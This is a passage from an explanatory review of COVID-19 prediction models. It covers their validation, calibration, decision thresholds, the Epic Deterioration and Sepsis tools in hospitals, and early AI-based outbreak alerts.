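Testing the same models in a new place gives a fairer comparison. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* (El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) applied four models from China to 1,634 patients in American veterans' hospitals, 29% of whom died. The developers had reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. Among the veterans, the AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.72, and all four models were poorly calibrated. One overestimated the risk of death across its whole range, while another underestimated it for low-risk patients and overestimated it for high-risk ones.

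Many untested models were nevertheless ready to use. Wynants and colleagues counted 161 that came as a web calculator, a chart or something similar, but 262 of the 381 lacked the underlying equation, which makes them hard to check independently. Commercial scores such as the Epic Deterioration Index, which American hospitals ran inside their records software, were also hard to check independently.

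### Why the published figures were too good

The most common fault was too little data. The median development study had 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome the model was meant to predict. If a team with a sample that size tests 50 blood measurements that have nothing to do with survival, two or three will appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A model that includes them will fit the patients it was developed on well but do worse on new ones, which is called overfitting.

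A model can perform much worse on new patients, even at the hospital where it was developed. In *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) used 11 measurements to train a model to predict death among the first 309 COVID-19 patients at the University of Illinois Hospital in Chicago, 38 of whom died. The model had an AUROC of 0.98 on those patients but 0.84 on the next 207 patients at the hospital. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, since the hospital's death rate changed over those months.

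Overfitting also shows up as a calibration slope below 1. In the London test, several models built on small Chinese samples had slopes of about 0.3, so the differences in risk they predicted between patients, measured in log odds, were about three times as large as the real differences.

Other studies went wrong by leaving patients out. Suppose that when a study ends, 20 of its 100 patients have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital. Some teams excluded patients like those 50, which here would give a death rate of 40%. The true rate would be 25% if five of the 50 later died, and 45% if 25 did. A model trained on the other 50 patients would overestimate the risk of death in the first case and underestimate it in the second. Wynants and colleagues think these exclusions partly explain why the death rate among hospital patients ranged from 8% to 46% across the studies. They recommend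 methods that count each patient for as long as the study followed them.

Some developers had no data on the event they cared about, so they predicted a similar one, called a proxy outcome. Eight of the 13 models for the general population used proxy outcomes, such as admission for flu or pneumonia instead of COVID-19.

### A COVID-19 model without COVID-19 patients

The COVID-19 Vulnerability Index was a proxy model of this kind, and its developers put it online early in the pandemic. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to predict who would go into hospital with pneumonia or a related illness, such as flu or acute bronchitis, in the three months after 30 September 2016. The model's inputs included age, sex, recent hospital stays and existing conditions. The developers reported an AUROC of 0.73.

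The idea was reasonable for March 2020, when nobody had large datasets on the new disease and data on other lung infections were the closest substitute. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* (Reps, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested the index on 41,381 people who had seen a doctor or visited an emergency department with COVID-19, to see whether it could pick out those who would go into hospital with pneumonia in the next 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.56 in South Korea, 0.53 among American veterans and 0.36 in Spain. The index also underestimated the risk.

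An AUROC of 0.36 means that someone who went into hospital usually had a lower score than someone who didn't. Reps and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In the formula, age alone lowers the predicted risk, but age combined with an illness such as heart failure raises it again. The Spanish records came from general practice and listed few of those illnesses, so only the part of the formula that lowers risk with age was left, and younger patients may have received the higher scores.

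The replication was imperfect. The test included adults of all ages, while the developers had used only people over 65, and Reps and colleagues had to translate the list of illnesses between coding systems. They tested only the simplest of the three versions because the developers had not released enough detail about the others. But the index also did poorly on flu patients, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.68 in 12 databases. The highest scores came from American insurance data, the kind it was built on. Reps and colleagues concluded that it should be used only to predict pneumonia admissions among older Americans. They did not know whether anyone had relied on it for medical decisions.

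### Three blood tests from Wuhan

The next model did not need a proxy outcome, because its developers had data from many real COVID-19 patients. In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2020), Yan and colleagues used machine learning to analyze blood samples from 485 people in the Wuhan region. The software selected three measurements: C-reactive protein, lactate dehydrogenase (LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), and lymphocytes (white blood cells whose numbers tend to fall in severe cases). The researchers combined these in a small decision tree and reported that it predicted death or survival more than ten days ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

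A doctor could use the tree without a computer. The tree predicted death if a patient's LDH was above 365 units per litre. For everyone else, the prediction depended on whether C-reactive protein was above 41.2 milligrams per litre and whether lymphocytes made up more than 14.7% of white cells. Any hospital can run these tests. In a passage quoted in Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*, the researchers suggested the tree for crowded hospitals that needed to "quickly prioritize patients".

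Gupta and colleagues tested the model on their London patients, using measurements from the day of admission. Its AUROC was 0.58, the lowest of all the models they tested for predicting death. The confidence interval, 0.49 to 0.67, included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Galanter and colleagues got 0.69 in Chicago.

Galanter and colleagues traced much of the problem to the first cut-off, an LDH of 365. The average LDH was 274 among the Wuhan patients and 386 among theirs, so the tree predicted death for many people who would survive. A few extreme values raised their average, and the median was only 297. Even so, at least a quarter of the patients with a result were above 365, at a hospital where about one in ten died. In London the median was 395. Nobody knows why LDH was higher in the two western cities, but people there may have come to hospital at a later stage of the illness.

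A hard cut-off makes such a difference more damaging. In a logistic regression, a slightly higher LDH slightly raises the predicted risk, but the tree makes the same prediction for a patient with an LDH of 366 as for one with 900. The tree also predicts an outcome instead of a risk, so a hospital can't correct it by adjusting an intercept and would have to find new cut-offs.

The claim that the tree can predict outcomes more than ten days ahead has a separate weakness. Patients had several blood samples each, many taken shortly before they died or went home, when the outcome was easier to predict. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* reports that the tree's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 0.97 one day before the outcome and 0.68 at 17 days. A hospital deciding which patients to prioritize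 needs the prediction on the day they arrive.

Results from elsewhere were mixed. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that the Wuhan model, tested on 120 patients in India, was 88% accurate at predicting death but only 65% accurate at predicting severity, which determines the beds and oxygen a patient needs. As with the accuracy figures for scan-reading software, the 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 120 died.

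*Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports that the tree also failed in a group of Dutch patients. It also describes a new model that uses the three blood markers plus age and sex. The new model's AUROC was 0.91 on the Italian patients used for training but 0.60 on another group, so new cut-offs alone might not have made the approach work.

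None of this shows that a model from Wuhan could not work elsewhere. Galanter and colleagues had expected such models to fail elsewhere, but their results changed their minds. They tested eight Chinese models, and three had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.89 in Chicago. The best used age, LDH and C-reactive protein, nearly the same inputs as the tree but with age in place of lymphocytes. *Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk* had reported an AUROC of 0.95 for this model on the patients used to build it, and only 0.61 on a separate group of 13. Thirteen patients are far too few to test a model reliably, and here they made a good model look bad. The Chicago figures are also uncertain, since they rest on 21 deaths, and none of the eight models could score every patient because some blood tests were missing.

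The results in the original papers did not predict which Chinese models would do well in Chicago. One model with a published AUROC of 0.99 scored 0.72 there, while another with a published AUROC of 0.88 scored 0.84.

### Age and oxygen as competitors

The London study also compared the models with a single measurement that any nurse can take when a patient arrives. Blood oxygen, measured while the patient breathed ordinary air, predicted deterioration (death or the need for breathing support beyond standard oxygen) with an AUROC of 0.76. Age predicted death equally well. The best of the 22 models reached 0.78.

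To judge whether a gap of that size has any practical value, Gupta and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a tool correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it flags wrongly:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome, and w is the odds at the chosen threshold. On the imaginary ward, a threshold of 30% gives w = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The badly calibrated model flags 15 patients who die and 5 who don't, so its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.43, or 0.13. With the correct risks, the hospital would flag 31 who die and 29 who don't, and the net benefit would be 0.19. Monitoring everyone would give a net benefit of 0.07.

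Gupta and colleagues made this comparison for every threshold up to 50%, after recalibrating each model to the London patients so that errors in the overall level of risk would not count against it. No model was consistently better than age alone or oxygen alone, and they recommended none of the COVID-19 models for routine use. The study did not compare the models with doctors, but a doctor already knows a patient's age and oxygen level, so a model that predicts no better than either gives her little useful information.

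The study tested early models on one hospital's patients from the first wave. It could not include models that needed CT scans or had unpublished formulas, and better models came later.

### The models that held up

Wynants and colleagues found seven new models at low risk of bias. All were British, and each was meant for a particular kind of patient.

PRIEST, a score for emergency departments, builds on NEWS2, which British hospitals already used for any ill patient. NEWS2 combines breathing rate, oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and alertness. PRIEST adds age, sex and how active the person normally is, from fully independent to bedbound, and predicts death or the need for organ support within 30 days. Its calibration was reasonable in other British emergency departments, but its developers didn't check whether calibration varied from one department to another.

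The model by Carr and colleagues predicts whether patients already admitted to hospital will die or enter intensive care within 14 days. It adds age and several blood results to NEWS2. An early version tied for the best AUROC in the London study, at 0.78, but tended to underestimate the risk. The developers also tested the model on patients outside the UK.

The ISARIC 4C Deterioration model has the same purpose, and its developers tested it the most thoroughly. Rishi Gupta, who had led the London study, also led this one. In *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) used records of 74,944 patients from 260 hospitals across England, Scotland and Wales. They chose candidate predictors in advance from earlier research and kept 11 that hospitals routinely record on admission. They then fitted the model on seven of eight NHS regions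 and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each region had served as the test. Finally, they tested the finished model on 8,239 patients in London, a ninth region whose data they had not used to build it.

The AUROC in London was 0.77, only slightly higher than that of oxygen saturation alone at University College Hospital. Calibration improved more, with an intercept of 0.00 and a slope of 0.96, so about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% did get worse. The model also had a higher net benefit than any other model the researchers could reproduce.

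QCovid is a set of four models for the general population. The British government used them to help decide whom to advise to shield at home. They predict hospital admission and death with COVID-19, separately for men and women, from age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and a range of existing illnesses. In external validation, the models underestimated risk for the people at highest risk, and recalibration corrected this. The models needed far more data than a hospital model because few people in the general population have the outcome being predicted. The median development study for models of this kind had more than 1.6 million people, of whom 1,867 had the outcome.

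The developers of these models all used large samples from many places, facts that staff already record, and outcomes that actually occurred in COVID-19 patients. Two of the models extended an existing score. Carr's model and the 4C model are plain logistic regressions, so the success didn't depend on advanced machine learning. That success is evidence against the view that predictions about COVID-19 patients were bound to be unreliable.

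Predicting deterioration is more complicated than predicting death because admission to intensive care is partly a decision by doctors, and it depends on the number of free beds and on what the patient has agreed to. A model trained on such outcomes learns something about hospital policy as well as about the disease.

### Recalibration

In *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score*, Wirth, Goetschi and colleagues (2022) tested two of the British models on patients admitted to a Zurich hospital in 2020. These were the Deterioration model and the same consortium's earlier points score, which runs from 0 to 21 and predicts death. The hospital did not measure urea, so they left that predictor out of both.

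Both models ranked the Swiss patients by risk at least as well as the British ones, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.85, but both overestimated the risk. In the band of 9 to 14 points, 31% of the British patients had died. At that rate, about 80 of the 254 Swiss patients in the band would have died, but 45 did. Across all patients, the calibration intercept for the Mortality Score was −1.00, so the true odds of death were about 37% of the predicted odds.

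Wirth and colleagues call this a slight overestimate, but their own figures suggest that it mattered. They calculated a measure of overall accuracy on which 0 is no better than assigning every patient the average risk. The Mortality Score had an AUROC of 0.85 but scored only 0.02 on this measure. It was excellent at sorting patients by risk, but the percentages it gave for each group were almost useless.

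The Zurich patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses, and only 10% of them died, compared with 32% in the British data. Some of the sickest had gone to intensive care units elsewhere, and many older patients had signed directives refusing intensive treatment. To adjust for these differences, the researchers re-estimated the model's intercept and kept every other weight, the same correction that would have worked on the imaginary ward.

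A hospital may have to repeat that repair. Vaccination, immunity from earlier infection, new variants and better treatment all change the risk of death for a patient with the same age and symptoms. Northwell's NOCOS calculator, built on first-wave patients, later overestimated deaths among New York's second-wave patients. Wynants and colleagues expect such changes to affect calibration more than ranking, and to harm general population models such as QCovid most. They suggest that a model for people already seeking care might last longer because it accounts for how ill the person is now, but nobody had confirmed this when they wrote.

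The ranking of patients by risk does seem to hold up in new groups of patients. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* reports an AUROC of 0.753 for the Mortality Score on a separate set of hospital patients, compared with 0.767 in the score's original validation.

Recalibration needs local patients with known outcomes, and a single hospital collects them slowly. Statisticians recommend at least 100 outcome events for an external validation, and the Zurich study had 55 deaths in ten months. By the time a hospital like that has 100, the variant and the treatments may have changed. Re-estimating one intercept takes less data than a full validation, and pooling records across hospitals, as Wynants and colleagues recommend, would speed up data collection. But the hospitals have to record the same information. *A study protocol of external validation of eight COVID-19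 prognostic models* describes a planned test on six groups of older patients that had to leave out PRIEST and QCovid because the patients' records lacked some of their predictors.

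## From a risk score to a decision at the bedside

Suppose a hospital's recalibrated model correctly gives a patient a 15% chance of getting worse. Staff still have to decide whether 15% is high enough to move her to a monitored bed. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that even a predicted risk of 40% is no help to a doctor who doesn't know whether 40% is high or low. Somebody has to choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a patient who gets worse against the harm of a needless alarm.

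### The rule for a threshold

If the patient was going to get worse, moving her to the monitored bed does her some good, B. If she was not, the move does some harm, H, such as a disturbed night, extra tests and the loss of a bed that someone else needed. With a risk of r, the expected gain from moving her is

r × B − (1 − r) × H

which is above zero when r is greater than H / (H + B). So staff should act when the risk exceeds the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds of this kind for doctors who must choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once.

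The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 20% if it is four times the harm. A threshold also implies a ratio of benefit to harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

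B measures how much the action helps the patient, which can be very little even when the illness is serious. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. If staff can do nothing for the patient, B is zero and no alarm is worth raising, however accurate it is.

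B may often be small in hospital wards. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) reviewed the records of 50 patients who got worse in a Minnesota hospital group in early 2021, only two of them clearly because of COVID-19. Of the 43 deteriorations they classified, they judged 23 clearly not preventable and 16 unlikely to be preventable. An early warning may still help such patients if it gets them to intensive care sooner.

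The previous section used net benefit to compare models with age and oxygen. Written with counts instead of percentages, the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of true alarms among n patients, FP is the number of false alarms, and p is the threshold risk. The last term works as an exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the position of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and must convert what he spent before subtracting it from what he earned. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm, and at 20% four do. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 patients in every 100 who will get worse, with no false alarms.

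### One alarm and 392 patients

Hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds during the pandemic. Epic Systems, an American company, sells the software in which many hospitals keep their patient records. Its index gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes from age, vital signs, nurses' assessments and blood tests. Epic developed it on patients from 2012 to 2016, before COVID-19. More than 100 American hospitals had the index, and many turned to it in 2020, when nobody had yet published a peer-reviewed evaluation of it for any group of patients.

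*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent check of the Deterioration Index. It followed 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital between March and May 2020, excluding people who went straight to intensive care. Of these, 103 later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Staff did not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced care. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79.

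Two intensive care doctors on the team helped choose a score of 68.8 as the cut-off for high risk. An alarm set at that score would have gone off for about 54 patients, or 14% of the total. About 40 of those patients got worse, a positive predictive value of 74%. The alarm would have missed about 63 others who got worse, so its sensitivity was only 39%. Half of the correct alarms would have come at least 24 hours before the patient got worse, but a quarter would have come less than an hour and a half before. The team chose the cut-off after seeing the results for these same patients, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

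Whether this alarm is good enough depends on the alternative. Suppose an alarm leads to a monitored bed, and the hospital could instead treat all 392 patients as high risk.

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Net benefit at p = 0.1 | Net benefit at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 68.8 | 40 | 14 | 63 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone as high risk | 103 | 289 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
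| Treat nobody as high risk | 0 | 0 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, monitoring everyone is much better than using the index, but at 20% the index is better. Only the weight given to a missed patient differs between the two columns; the patients, scores and cut-off are the same. Monitoring everyone finds 63 more patients who will get worse, but it also puts 275 more people in monitored beds unnecessarily, or about 4.4 for each extra patient found. A hospital should monitor everyone if it accepts that trade-off and use the index if it doesn't. The two policies tie at a threshold of about 19%.

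The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a hospital with a 10% threshold would lower the alarm cut-off from 68.8, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer patients. Singh and colleagues found no cut-off that gave both a high sensitivity and a high positive predictive value, so the hospital would still have to choose between them. It also could not simply set the alarm at a score of 10, because the scores overstate the risk when read as percentages.

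The comparison also assumes 392 monitored beds, which a hospital in the middle of a surge may not have. When beds are short, using one needlessly may deprive another patient, so H rises and the threshold rises with it. The same doctors could reasonably use a threshold of 10% in a quiet month and 20% during a surge.

Hospitals also wanted to know which patients they could safely move somewhere less intensive, such as a field hospital. Singh and colleagues looked at 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not got worse. Later, 10% of those whose score had never passed 37.9 did get worse. The paper gives the size of this low-risk group as both 14 patients and 13%, which cannot both be right, and its other figures imply about 50 patients. The researchers advised against moving patients on the score alone. A 10% risk might be acceptable only if the field hospital has oxygen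 and an ambulance on site.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the specificity at this cut-off in the Michigan study as 80%, but the original counts give 95%. At 80%, about 58 of the 289 patients who stayed stable would have set off the alarm, and only about 41% of alarms would have been right. The review also uses the wrong specificity to calculate how much an alarm should change a doctor's mind. On its figures, an alarm doubles the odds that a patient will get worse, whereas on the original figures it multiplies them by eight.

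### The same score in other hospitals

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, published between January 2018 and August 2025. The Deterioration Index had an average AUROC of 0.79 across seven studies and about 543,000 hospital stays, almost the same as the 0.80 that Epic had reported. But individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, with the lowest figure coming from a group of 500 COVID-19 patients. COVID-19 alone is unlikely to explain the low figure, since another study found an AUROC of 0.80 for both COVID-19 patients and other patients at the University of Michigan.

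The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn staff before a patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the pooled figure was 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

A hospital can't tell from an average of this kind how many alarms its nurses will get, and that number depends heavily on how researchers count. Byrd and colleagues ran the Deterioration Index silently in eight Minnesota hospitals from January to May 2021, on 13,737 patients with all kinds of illness. They treated each 15-minute score as a separate prediction and checked whether the patient got worse within the next 12 hours. At a cut-off of 68.3, almost the same as the one used in Michigan, the positive predictive value was 10%, compared with 74% in Michigan.

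Part of this gap is real, because about one in ten Minnesota patients got worse, compared with one in four in Michigan. But much of it comes from different ways of counting. Singh and colleagues counted each patient once, as flagged if the score ever reached the cut-off, and counted the alarm as correct if the patient got worse at any later time in the stay. If a patient's score stays high for two days before she gets worse, their method counts one correct alarm, while the Minnesota method counts nearly 200 predictions and treats about three-quarters of them as wrong because they came too early.

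Both methods are reasonable. The Michigan figure suits a hospital that sends one alert when a patient's score first crosses the threshold, and the Minnesota figure suits one where nurses look at the current score whenever they open a record. Epic itself switched to counting predictions in late 2022 because it considered this closer to what clinicians experience, and its reported AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

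When each score is counted separately, all the cut-offs available to the Minnesota hospitals were unattractive. At 37.4, the index flagged half of the scores that came shortly before a deterioration, but staff would have had to check 48 flagged scores to find one that was right. At 68.3, they would have had to check only 10, but the index would have flagged just 8% of the scores that came shortly before a deterioration.

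A single cut-off for all patients also misses deterioration more often in some groups than in others. Among patients who got worse, the index was only 56% as likely to raise an alarm for those under 60 as for older ones. Its alarms for younger patients were also right more often, which suggests that a lower cut-off would be better for them. Sensitivity was lower for American Indian and Alaska Native patients too, though that finding rests on only 33 deteriorations. Singh and colleagues had found no difference by race or sex in Michigan, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

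A hospital unhappy with these choices could use another score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays. NEWS, a simple score that staff can add up without a computer, did better than the Epic index. The positive predictive value of NEWS was at least 20% higher in relative terms, and the Epic index did not offer a better balance between alerts and patients found at any threshold. At the high-risk cut-off, the median warning was eight hours with NEWS and one hour with the index. An hour may be enough to call a doctor, but it leaves little time to prevent the deterioration.

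Patel and colleagues advise every hospital to first run a tool silently on its own patients, then set the threshold by net benefit for its intended use instead of following the vendor's general guidance. Few hospitals had time to do this in March 2020.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

At the University of Michigan, the Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert when the score reached 6 out of 100, and other hospitals used 5 or 6. Epic intends the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. If the score really were that probability, alerting at 6% would mean treating a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. That is defensible for sepsis, but such a low threshold produces a lot of alarms. In one pre-pandemic Michigan study that Patel and colleagues include, the alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases, with about seven false alerts for each correct one.

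The hospitals' patients then changed with the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. In the third week before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered one. In the third week after it, they had a third fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363), so 21% of patients triggered one.

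Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which sent home many of the healthier patients, who rarely set off alerts. That would raise the percentage of patients with alerts but not the total number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model used to score them. This is dataset shift, where the patients a model is used on differ from those in its training data. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

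Michigan's nurses reported the rise in alerts before anyone had analysed it. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan evaluation of the Deterioration Index and also worked on this study, said in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable". The hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

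The pause makes sense in terms of H and B. An alert takes several minutes of a nurse's time, which was far more valuable in April 2020 than in January. A needless alert also teaches staff to ignore the next one. So H had gone up, while B had probably gone down for patients whose organ damage came from a virus. The old threshold of 6 no longer matched the hospital's priorities, even if the model was as accurate as before.

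Nobody knows whether the pause harmed any patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that across 18 studies, patients had a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. Those studies covered many different systems, and the association may partly reflect other improvements that hospitals made at the same time. Wong and colleagues, however, thought that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes.

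A better model would have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.86, well above the pooled figure for Epic's model. At the threshold its evaluators chose, it still raised six false alerts for every true one, because only 3.3% of the patients had sepsis.

### Whether showing a score changed care

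The Michigan and Minnesota evaluations of the Deterioration Index measured how good its predictions were. A hospital that buys a tool also wants to know whether patients do better when staff can see its scores, which requires comparing them with similar patients whose scores are hidden. Even studies described as clinical trials often lacked this comparison. *Prediction of respiratory decompensation in Covid-19 patients using machine learning* reports the READY trial, which enrolled 197 COVID-19 patients in five American health systems in spring 2020. The trial tested how well an algorithm predicted who would need a ventilator within 24 hours, but not whether the predictions helped patients.

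NYU Langone Health in New York compared patients whose doctors saw a model's risk score with patients whose doctors did not. Its researchers had built the model to find COVID-19 patients who were unlikely to have any serious event in the next 96 hours and so might be ready to go home. In earlier testing, 93% of the patients it marked as low risk had no such event. Major, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge*, report on its use in the records software of four hospitals between May and December 2020. The software assigned patients to two groups by an internal identification number. For one group, doctors saw a score in green, orange or red that updated every 30 minutes. For the other, they saw a grey "NA".

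The main comparison covered 1,010 patients who had at least one green score and went home alive without needing intensive care. Their median stay after the first green score was 3.18 days when doctors could see the score and 3.23 days when they could not, a difference of about an hour. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a day.

Major and colleagues concluded that showing the score was safe, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on length of stay. Within 30 days of discharge, 20.9% of patients in the group with visible scores returned to hospital, compared with 18.0% in the other group, and 8 died, compared with 3. Deaths in hospital and moves to hospice care were less common in the group with visible scores, at 7.0% compared with 9.0%. All of these differences could easily be due to chance, but too few patients died after discharge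 for the trial to detect a modest harm.

Part of the reason for the result is that a low risk score did not always lead to discharge. A patient very unlikely to get worse might still have a fever or need oxygen, and some nursing homes required a negative test before admission. Only about half of the patients had COVID-19 symptoms as their main diagnosis, so many of the others stayed in hospital for other reasons. The developers had also trained the model during the first surge, when doctors were under pressure to free beds. By the summer, doctors had room to keep stable patients for another day of observation, and many preferred to.

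The other reasons concern how staff used the score. At one site, five of the 22 hospital doctors who regularly treated COVID-19 patients had added it to their patient lists. The fuller report came up on screen about four times per patient per week, so a patient could turn green and wait more than a day before anybody noticed. A doctor who checked only in the morning could be up to 23.5 hours late, when the researchers hoped to save 12 hours. Nobody was assigned to look for green patients and arrange for them to go home. Doctors also saw scores for some patients but not others, and may have learned from the visible scores which patients were ready to leave. That would have shrunk any difference between the groups. The researchers planned to withdraw the model.

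From January 2021, Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index on four general wards, for patients with and without COVID-19. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted their nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and agree on a plan. In an earlier test at the hospital, only about one in five alarms at that cut-off were correct, and the alarms caught about one in five deteriorations.

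Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, had no randomised control group, so they compared about 950 patients whose highest scores fell within seven points of the alert cut-off of 65. A patient whose highest score was 64 is much like one whose highest score was 66, but only the second set off an alert. They estimated that the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The same analysis of patients from before the scheme started found no such difference at 65.

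The estimate is uncertain and applies only to patients with scores close to 65. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, and includes zero when the comparison takes in patients more than about nine points from the line. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. Staff also decide when to make emergency calls and transfers, so a nurse and doctor who had just met about a patient may have felt less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient was no better off.

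Still, a mediocre score with a clear response attached seems to have changed what happened on the wards, while an accurate score that staff could consult if they wished did not. The two hospitals had different aims, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Stanford's planners had expected the response to matter. Their protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, defines the intervention as the combination of the model, the way its predictions reach staff, and the work that nurses and doctors then do. Gallo and colleagues could not separate these parts, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the model's choice of patients and how much from making a nurse and a doctor stop and discuss a sick patient.

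## Forecasting the epidemic

Risk scores apply to patients who have already reached the hospital. Officials deciding whether to order ventilators or close schools needed to know how many people would fall ill in the coming weeks, and before anyone could forecast that, someone had to notice the new disease.

### The alerts of December 2019

HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, scans online news and social media for signs of spreading disease. It sent an alert about unidentified pneumonia cases in Wuhan at 11:12 pm on 30 December 2019, according to a timeline by two Associated Press journalists reported in The Next Web (2020). The software rated the alert's seriousness at a middling three.

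Marjorie Pollack, deputy editor of ProMED, an email network of health professionals, had seen the signs four hours before HealthMap's alert. She had received a message about a Chinese social media post that discussed a notice of "unexplained pneumonia" from a Wuhan health agency. She sent her team to investigate, so their alert went out slightly after HealthMap's but contained more information.

The Canadian company BlueDot received most of the early press attention. Early on 31 December its system found a Mandarin article about 27 people with pneumonia, all linked to a wet market in Wuhan. Medical Xpress' *How a Canadian start-up used AI to track China virus* (2020) reports that the software flagged the phrases "pneumonia" and "cause unknown", and that BlueDot sent its clients a first alert at 10 am. The clients were government agencies, airlines and hospitals, and BlueDot used flight data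 to work out where passengers from an affected city would land. Its own experts review what the system flags, according to AIwire's *Detecting Coronavirus* (2020).

All of these alerts depended on something a person in China had already written, whether a health agency's notice, a newspaper article or a worried doctor's post. The software scanned far more text than any team could, and faster, but it was much worse than people at assessing how serious the news was.

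In an earlier test on past outbreaks, BlueDot's system missed some but found the others an average of 43 days before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced them, according to the University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health*. This record is hard to interpret because the average leaves out the outbreaks the system missed. A health ministry would also want to know how many of the alerts were false alarms.

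Fortune (2020) reports that Metabiota, a San Francisco company that also used AI to detect pandemics, had to update its data after China banned movement in some regions. Early simulations of the spread had relied on past air travel, which no longer matched how people were travelling.

It is unclear whether the head start made much difference. The public alerts came a week before the first COVID-19 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and ten days before the WHO's, according to the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021). There is little public record of what BlueDot's clients did with their alerts. In the UK, the government's emergency science committee, SAGE, first met on 22 January 2020, and the first lockdown came on 23 March, nearly 12 weeks after the alerts. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the committee's modelling group,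 said it was "no secret" by the end of February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. Heather Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called that February "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

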